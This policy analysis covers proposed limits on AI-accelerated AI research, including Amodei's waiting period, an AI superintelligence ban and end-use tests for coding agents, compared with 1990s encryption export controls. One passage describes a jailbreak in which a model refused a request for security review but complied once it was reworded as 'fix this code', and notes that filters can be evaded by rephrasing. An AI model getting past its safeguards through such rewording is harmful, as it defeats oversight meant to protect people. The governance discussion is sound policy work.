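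On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments for new models, independent tests, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. The last would include "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

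Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would keep the cycle of AI building AI from running out of control and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

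Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period might grow. Work on security and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) is exempt, and Business Today reports that this work can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the rule came weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

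The wait restricts what a developer does with its new model, so it would not affect commercial coding agents. A bank could keep repairing its payment software with any model on sale, and the developer's own engineers could keep using older models for research. The published terms leave a gap if a company releases a model before its wait is over, because a rival laboratory could buy access and use the model in its own research on the first day, unless the law also covered customers.

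The rule needs a trigger, but "advances the frontier" sets no numerical threshold, so a company with a modest upgrade might reasonably decide that the rule does not apply. Amodei's proposed law would have a government agency set thresholds, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a programmer who uses coding agents daily. The agency would then have to measure capability, which is harder than counting training operations but closer to what worries people.

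Once the wait applies, an end-use test determines how the new model may be used. Three days after training ends, for example, an engineer may ask the model to find holes in her company's network or help her test whether it deceives its supervisors, but she may not ask it for a better mix of training data for its successor. Asking it to repair the billing system does not count as research.

Some work can advance both safety and capabilities. In the experiment that Anthropic published in April, agents looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. That was safety research, but developers also train models with supervision, so a better method might make the next model more capable. A tool that runs safety tests faster may run capability tests faster too, and if the new model fixes a fault that has been crashing jobs across a cluster, every project there benefits. The BIS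 exclusion for recommender systems handles mixed uses strictly, through the word "exclusively". If Amodei's exemption used the same word, much useful safety work would have to wait. Without that word, a company could describe a good deal of capability research as safety work.

A company running a model on its own servers is better placed to enforce an end-use rule than most exporters, who never learn what happens to their goods. It can log every job that calls the new model and show the log to an inspector, who could check fairly easily whether anyone used the model during the wait. Deciding whether a particular job was safety work would take judgement. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could decide this, but Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days, keeps such a log or publishes it.

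Evaluators would also need to see how a laboratory uses its models, and those details are commercially valuable. thezvi, a newsletter that supports embedded evaluators, reports that the companies have withheld full employee access from these evaluators to protect intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are consistent with that.

Anthropic has separately delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Outsiders cannot check the original date, but Tech Trenches points out that the company's October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

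### A ban and two open statements

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stronger measure in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator.

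The permanent ban depends on what the finished system can do, so it would not affect a coding agent until the agent, or the model inside it, counted as superintelligent. A model that programs better than most people but fails at other tasks would presumably not count. The temporary pause would apply sooner. Because it covers development by people as well as by machines, officials would not need to decide whether an engineer's coding agent was assisting her or doing the research itself, but they would still have to define advanced development. Under the pause, a company could probably keep selling its current coding agent but might be unable to replace it.

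Two open statements also call for limits, but neither gives an engineer a way to tell whether a particular use of a coding agent would be allowed. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, and tens of thousands of people signed it. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asked other leading companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

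### Is the wait too short?

The most specific criticism of the waiting period came two days after the essay, in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

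These figures depend on a model of events that have not happened, so the exact number of days means little. They rest on a more general point, which is that a laboratory that waits loses only its new model's improvement over the previous one. That loss would be larger if each new model were a big advance, which is also when a pause for inspection would matter most.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval.

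Amodei has partial answers. The wait is one of five principles, and regulators could also block a model outright. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports his view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. This is true, but the new model's predecessor can continue the same work. He rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a four-month delay could use up a third to two-thirds of the lead, unless Chinese companies waited too. This is a fair argument for keeping the wait short, but it also means that a unilateral American wait could hardly provide the year or two he hoped for in September.

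Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic will push for such a law. He agrees with many of the proposals but says that the company's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that did none of the things in the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the draft, which leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

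### Would it protect the largest companies?

By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, worried that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also said Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, could easily afford government tests, a resident evaluator and a wait of up to 90 days. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with far less money.

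Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to rules the company had supported with exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending.

This is a better defence of the waiting period than of the other principles. Testing and evaluators cost roughly the same however large the company is, so they are a bigger burden on a small one. A waiting period mainly delays the company with the best new model, which has to leave it idle while a competitor below the threshold can use its own best model immediately and may be able to buy access to the leader's. A smaller company would face the same delay once it caught up, and might have fewer older models good enough to keep its researchers productive. Amodei's plan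 has no bill text or sponsor yet, so the size of that burden depends on where an agency would put the threshold.

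## The six tests applied to a coding agent

Under any of these proposals, someone would eventually have to decide whether a piece of programming counts as AI research. Suppose three customers ask the same commercial coding agent to make a neural network training program run three times faster without worsening the results.

- A bank's fraud team retrains a model every night on card payments. The run takes nine hours on eight H100 chips.
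- A university group trains small language models to study how they learn, and publishes its code. Its run takes two weeks on 64 chips.
- An engineer at a frontier AI company is testing a new mix of training data for the company's next model. She starts small, with nine hours on eight chips.

The agent does the same thing each time. It runs the program, measures where the time goes, and finds that the chips stand idle for a third of it while the program prepares the next batch of data. Preparing batches in advance makes the program 1.5 times as fast. The program also uses 32-bit numbers where 16-bit ones would do, and switching to 16-bit roughly doubles the speed, making the program about three times as fast as it was originally. The agent then reruns the program's checks. This is ordinary work for a coding agent. Claude Opus 4 averaged about the same speed-up on Anthropic's test in May 2025.

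Suppose also that lawmakers want to restrict the company's request but not the other two. The customers are invented, and the verdicts below are inferences from how the earlier rules worked, not agency rulings.

| Test | The rule, worded for this case | Bank | University | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Restrict training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free | Restricted | Free |
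| Function | Restrict agents' work that speeds up the training of neural networks | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Design purpose | Restrict agents specially designed for AI research | Free | Free | Free |
| End use | Restrict work that will help to build a more capable general-purpose model | Free | Unclear | Restricted |
| End user | Restrict listed frontier developers | Free | Free | Restricted |
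| Publication | Restrict by function, but exempt published work | Restricted | Free | Restricted |

### Threshold and function

The threshold in the first row comes from the draft treaty. Eight H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in nine hours, so the company's experiment is far below the threshold. The university's run is above it even if its program uses only a third of the chips' peak speed. Lowering the threshold to cover the company's run would also cover the bank's, because the two are the same size. This problem would be common, since about half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites took no more than roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations to develop.

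The agent's work would also not show up in the count of operations, because the faster program performs about as many as the old one and only finishes sooner. The engineer can then run three experiments in the time that one used to take. Limits on hardware have a similar weakness. Under the BIS rule on rented computing, a covered company can rent up to 757 H100s before its supplier needs a licence. If the agent triples the speed of its program, those chips do the work of 2,271 running the old program.

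The 40-bit limit on encryption had the same strengths and weaknesses. Companies could tell whether they complied, but the protection a 40-bit key gave changed every year. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) disputes the premise of similar limits on AI, that national security risks grow in proportion to the computing used to train frontier language models. Moving the threshold to the model behind the agent would not distinguish the three customers, because they all use the same model. Graded levels of autonomy would not distinguish them either, because the agent does an equal share of the work in each case.

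A function test restricts all three customers because the agent produces the same output for each, a faster training program. When officials freed authentication products from the munitions rules, they could distinguish them from encryption products by whether the output was a readable message or a scrambled one. A narrower rule that covered only programs that train language models would free the bank until it began training one to read customers' messages, but it would still restrict the university.

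Officials could also look at the content of an agent's answer. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that a missile guidance schematic poses the same risk in a leaked document as in an AI chat window, because the harm comes from the information. This test is sensible for schematics, but it cannot separate these three customers, who all receive the same few changes to the same kind of code.

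A test based on the wording of a request does worse, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who had helped to renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, for her opinion of the paper behind that episode. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris's account is specific, but she heard only one side of the dispute. Similarly, a filter that refused to "speed up research on our next model" would probably accept "make this script faster".

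### Design purpose

A design-purpose test would leave all three customers unrestricted, including the one it was meant to restrict, because the agent's maker built it for programming in general. Under the EAR, a record of developing a part for general use can take it out of the "specially designed" category. But the test would restrict an agent that a university had built only for machine-learning experiments, even if students used it on tiny models. The 2013 definition of intrusion software had a similar result. It covered malware sandboxes, which were specially designed to operate hostile code, but not the exploits that governments bought.

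The maker's records might not be clear anyway. Toner and colleagues observe that AI research is one of the uses that model builders know best, so they develop and test models in ways that suit it. An agent sold to banks may therefore have gained some of its skill from deliberate tuning for AI research. According to *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, the American control list typically covers intangible goods because of their connection to defence purposes or physical goods. A coding agent has no such connection. CyberSecPolitics (2018), a blog critical of the intrusion software entry, made the related complaint that people can judge objectively what a piece of hardware is by looking at it.

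The design-purpose test works better if officials apply it to the program rather than the agent. Since 2010, the encryption rules have excluded products whose primary function is not security, communications or computing. By analogy, the bank's training program would be unrestricted because it exists to catch fraud, while the company's would be restricted because it exists to train general-purpose models. The university's program would probably still be restricted, because it produces language models. But the agent's provider would need to know each program's main purpose, whereas a refrigerator seller already knows what its product is for.

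### End use and end user

The test of what the customer will do with the faster program comes closest to what lawmakers want. It would restrict the company but not the bank. The university's case is harder, because a study of how small models learn may produce a better way of training large ones, and the group may not know this until the study is finished. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export controls can cover unlisted items because of their end use or end user, so a government could restrict a general-purpose agent without defining it.

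The evidence would come mostly from the customer. The test would miss a job for an AI company if the contractor it hired described the work as fraud detection. An official who presumed that the AI company's own engineer was doing restricted work would restrict her by mistake if she were only speeding up a model that sorts customer complaints. The 1998 encryption rules for online shops had this weakness, since a shop's reports contained little information about what it encrypted. The American intrusion software rule still depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know.

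End use is also hard to establish if no person has decided on it. Suppose the company tells an agent to keep its cluster running efficiently, and overnight the agent speeds up a slow program that nine projects share. The purpose of that work is whatever the nine projects are for. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing a stage of adoption in which "most agents are kicked off by Claude". Cherny places Anthropic one stage below that. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. An inspector could still ask these people what they wanted, but their answers would describe less and less of the work.

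The end-user test is the easiest to apply, because few companies train frontier models and officials could list them. It would wrongly restrict a listed company's payroll staff when they used the agent to repair a web form. It would miss a start-up founded last month, or a university group that a listed company funds. Encryption exporters had trouble establishing who controlled a foreign customer, and BIS had to list seven other names for the spyware maker Candiru. An AI developer with thousands of chips would find it harder to hide behind a new name, so the list might work better here than it did for spyware.

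In June 2026 the government sorted users by nationality, which would have led to errors in both directions. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian analyst on the bank's fraud team use Fable for her model, while an American engineer could have used Fable to train its successor. Writing in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Graylin and Rosenwasser object that such policies lock AI companies' own engineers out of their flagship models, even though foreign talent helped create the American lead.

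### Publication

Exempting published work would leave the university unrestricted and restrict the bank, although the bank's changes never leave its own servers and any AI company can copy the university's. The exemption for printed source code survived the 1990s because of free speech and the futility of licensing what is already public, and both reasons apply equally to a training method.

In this example, the exemption would leave very little to control. Engineers already know how to prepare data in advance and use 16-bit numbers, so customers are paying for someone to find which known technique fits their program and apply it. The agent supplies labour, whereas the earlier rules mostly controlled things and information. BIS said its intrusion software rule does not control services. Its order on Fable departed from that approach, and so would a limit on automated AI research, because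 that limit would restrict the work itself.

### Two exemptions for research

The 2017 exclusions from the intrusion software rules and Anthropic's waiting period both exempt some research based on its purpose. The exclusions cover repairing flaws, and the waiting period exempts work on making AI secure and aligned. In both cases, an inspector may find the same code in exempt and non-exempt research.

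Suppose a researcher writes a script to check whether a company has repaired a flaw in its server. The script has to attempt the attack, which fails if the flaw has been repaired and otherwise reveals a way in. Now suppose a safety team at the AI company, three days into the wait, uses the new model to triple the speed of a program that trains small models to deceive, so that the team can test methods of catching them. The company's capability researchers use the same program, so their models will also train three times faster.

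The similarity ends with the recipient. These are inferences from the two texts, which differ in what they give an inspector to check.

| | Vulnerability exclusion, 2017 | Safety-research exemption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To resolve the vulnerability | To make models safe or secure |
| Who receives the work | Someone responsible for the repair, usually at another organisation | The company that already has it |
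| What an inspector can check | The recipient's role and the message | The company's own records of who used the model and why |
| What happens to the result | A repair makes the attack useless on that machine | A faster program stays useful for any project |
| Effect of a delay | Attackers have longer to use the flaw | The safety work starts later; a delay for other projects is the aim of the rule |

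When someone emails a report of a software flaw, officials can find out whether the recipient repairs software. The safety team's result has no such recipient, and it may reach the capability researchers in the next routine update of the company's shared code without anyone sending it to them.

The last row suggests a remedy that was not available under the vulnerability rules. The company could let the safety team use its faster program at once but keep the change out of the shared code until the wait ends. This would cause little trouble if the wait were 14 days. Over 60 to 90 days, the two versions would diverge and engineers would have to reconcile them later, so the company would be tempted to call the change minor and merge it early. An inspector could check the date of a merge without deciding what the work was for. Ideas would be harder to hold back, since researchers on the two teams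 talk to each other.

Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that could help with the remaining judgement. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. The audit is meant to check that humans understand what their company is building, but the auditor could also ask who wanted a change and which projects now use it. This would work only if somebody could answer, and Bodkin and colleagues fear that is becoming less common.

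Moussouris doubts that anyone can make the distinction inside the model without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The same is probably true of the threefold speed-up, because a model that could not make training code faster would also be worse at speeding up the bank's other programs. An exemption therefore has to depend on the people and records around the model.

### The case for the comparison

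*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with encryption before coding agents existed. It noted that both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It predicted that governments would turn to the same controls by default, and cited the Wassenaar rules on network security tools as a warning. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports Flynn's argument that export controls on general-purpose models would harm innovation and would fail because people could evade them in the same ways they pirate software.

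*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) draws the same lesson from the 1990s, that export controls work poorly on software people can copy at almost no cost, and says open-weight models raise the problem again. It adds a case from satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If a country can switch off something others depend on, even its allies will want a substitute. Encryption firms had feared that their customers would react the same way.

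The strongest evidence for the comparison comes from the security professionals who opposed the order on Fable. More than 100 of them signed a letter to the Commerce Secretary, which SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes as saying that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Like Anthropic, they said the jailbreak had only enabled ordinary code review, which other models could also do, including Kimi 2.7, an open-source Chinese model. They were applying both the foreign availability argument and the objection to the 2013 definition to a coding model. Moussouris, who made both objections to Wassenaar's rules, thinks many foreign and open-weight models will match Fable and Mythos within months.

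This argument applies most clearly to rules about who may have a model. If an American provider refused the bank's request, the bank could use an open-weight model instead, since a leading model could already achieve a threefold speed-up in early 2025. The argument is weaker against a rule on what an American AI company may do with its own new model. The company would still have to follow the rule if a Chinese substitute existed, and if the substitute were as good, the company would lose nothing by waiting.

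### What the provider can see

In the 1990s, a company that sold an encryption program could not see what the customer encrypted, and neither could the government. A coding agent usually runs on the provider's computers, or at least sends its requests there. In the example, the provider could see that the bank's program reads card payments and sorts them into two groups, and that the company's program reads text and sits in the same folder as the code for a much larger model. An end-use test could therefore use evidence that encryption exporters had no way to collect.

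A provider can also act on what it sees, even after the sale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail in their aims, says that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes restricting which queries a hosted model may run, at what scale and for whom, alongside computing thresholds and checks on cloud customers. A hosted agent gives someone other than the user access from the start, which is what the government had wanted from key recovery.

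The same arrangement makes mistakes more harmful. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn at any time without notice, and that when this happened in June 2026, businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Nobody could have switched off 40-bit encryption like this. A provider that screened every session for AI research would also read a lot of private code, including the bank's.

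Someone who can see a session may still not understand it. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and Scher compares this to classifying what AI chips are doing. But mining has a fairly distinctive pattern, while the bank's run and the company's look alike from outside, with eight chips busy for nine hours. Anyone who wanted to disguise the company's run as the bank's could rename some files. The Atlantic Council points out that verifying who is really behind an account has long been a problem in the spyware trade. When one country tightened its controls on spyware, sellers moved to another.

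Customers can also avoid the provider's monitoring altogether by running a model on their own chips. Scher considers restricting chips to approved models and names the closest precedent, digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Provider monitoring is therefore an advantage over the encryption rules only while the best agents are hosted. A rule on frontier companies depends less on such monitoring, because the companies are known and inspectors can visit their offices.

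### Supplier and user in one company

Export control relies on a transfer from one party to another. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says that the government used powers built around discrete transfers of an identifiable item to regulate a continuously available service. The engineer in the example is even further from the model the law assumes, because she uses her employer's agent on her employer's chips to improve her employer's product, and nothing is sold or crosses a border.

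IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, from an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the June order may have been an AI safety intervention that used the wrong legal tool, export control, because it was the only one immediately available. This seems right about internal research, since the order could keep Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the models but did not restrict what an American engineer did with them.

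When a seller and a buyer are separate, each has some reason to ask questions about the other. BIS relies on this in its rule on rented computing, which counts a customer's refusal to explain itself against the exporter. An AI company that uses its own model would be certifying its conduct to itself. It holds the records of both sides, though, so an inspector could see in one place which model an engineer used, on which program and for which project. Sarma and colleagues found that the laboratories do not report such things systematically.

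Enforcing a limit on AI research is more awkward if a frontier company uses a rival's agent, because the provider would have to read its competitor's training code and decide whether to refuse the work. The provider might refuse too readily, and even if it did not, the competitor would have good grounds for complaint. Export controls did not require Netscape to police Microsoft's encryption. For coding agents, an outside body would probably have to make the decision.

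### Scarce chips

*The Chip, Not the Code*, by the newsletter writer juliangretzinger, makes the most direct argument against the comparison. Encryption spread because it is mathematics and costs nothing to reproduce. The transformer's design and training techniques are public, but turning them into a frontier model still takes enormous computing power, which comes from a small number of suppliers. Governments can therefore restrict frontier AI in a way they could never restrict encryption.

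Vermeer (2024) gives a more guarded version in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND that compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls have concentrated on things that inspectors can track, such as fissile material and weapons tests, because secret knowledge leaks and cannot be made secret again. Encryption had no such physical asset, and he calls its history a cautionary tale. AI could resemble either nuclear technology or encryption, depending on whether dangerous models continue to need special hardware. Chatham House is more doubtful. It says that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

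The example supports part of each view. The agent needs only a few chips and probably less than a day to find the speed-up, and nobody could police that. But the benefit grows with the number of chips that run the faster code. For the bank, a program three times faster does on eight chips what used to need 24. If the company's test succeeds and the company uses the same changes in a run on 10,000 chips, it gains the equivalent of another 20,000. An official deciding which requests matter could start with the size of the cluster where the code will eventually run, and large clusters are hard to hide. The encryption rules had no equivalent, because a strong encryption program worked equally well on one cheap computer.

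This only helps with frontier companies. It would not reveal a group that is content to run a published model on a few dozen chips, and each speed-up reduces the number of chips such a group needs.

### Companies that ask for limits

Software companies fought the encryption controls in Congress and in the press for most of a decade. Anthropic, by contrast, has asked for a legal limit on its own research. A regulator would learn more from willing companies than the State Department learned from vendors who left out encryption to avoid dealing with the department.

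Vermeer thinks this kind of agreement determines whether controls last. He credits the early success of encryption policy to a 1979 partnership between the NSA, the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education, which persuaded academics that some review of their papers was legitimate. As banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption, companies felt shut out of the decisions and the agreement broke down. Geneticists voluntarily paused certain experiments until they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. When scientists later debated editing human embryos, more people had a stake and the participants agreed on less. In 2018 a researcher in China announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's regulations.

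These cases suggest that AI companies may stop supporting limits that cost them money. The encryption rules weakened the products that software companies sold. The waiting period delays only an AI company's own research, not its products, so Anthropic can support it without losing customers. Support would be much harder to keep for a rule that made providers refuse work for AI researchers, or for universities that looked like them. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that a 2023 call for a pause in AI development had failed promptly and that even many of its signers had ignored it.

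### The cost of a missed case

The last difference is how many enforcement failures would be tolerable. If the NSA failed to stop one export, it lost the chance to read some messages. Vermeer considers the security risks from the spread of encryption smaller than those discussed for AI. Toner and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside and suddenly have a very large impact. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible.

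Whether blocking a type of request is justified depends heavily on the evidence that it comes from frontier AI research. Let *p* be the chance that a request is frontier AI research, *M* the harm from missing it and *C* the harm from wrongly blocking a customer. Blocking all such requests does more good than harm only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If one in 10,000 requests to speed up a training program comes from frontier research, a miss has to be more than 9,999 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If the provider looks only at requests linked to very large clusters, and one in ten of those is frontier research, the threshold falls to nine times.

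Much of the disagreement about these proposals comes from differing beliefs about *M*, which neither side can measure. People who believe it is enormous will accept a crude test that others would reject. Vermeer notes that scenarios of AI catastrophe are less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war, which policymakers found easier to act on. One missed speed-up would also do very little harm, perhaps saving a company a few days. Toner's group worries about thousands of small improvements, each of which helps to produce the next. A rule that judged one request at a time could get nearly all of them right and still miss this danger, which would lie in the company's research as a whole.
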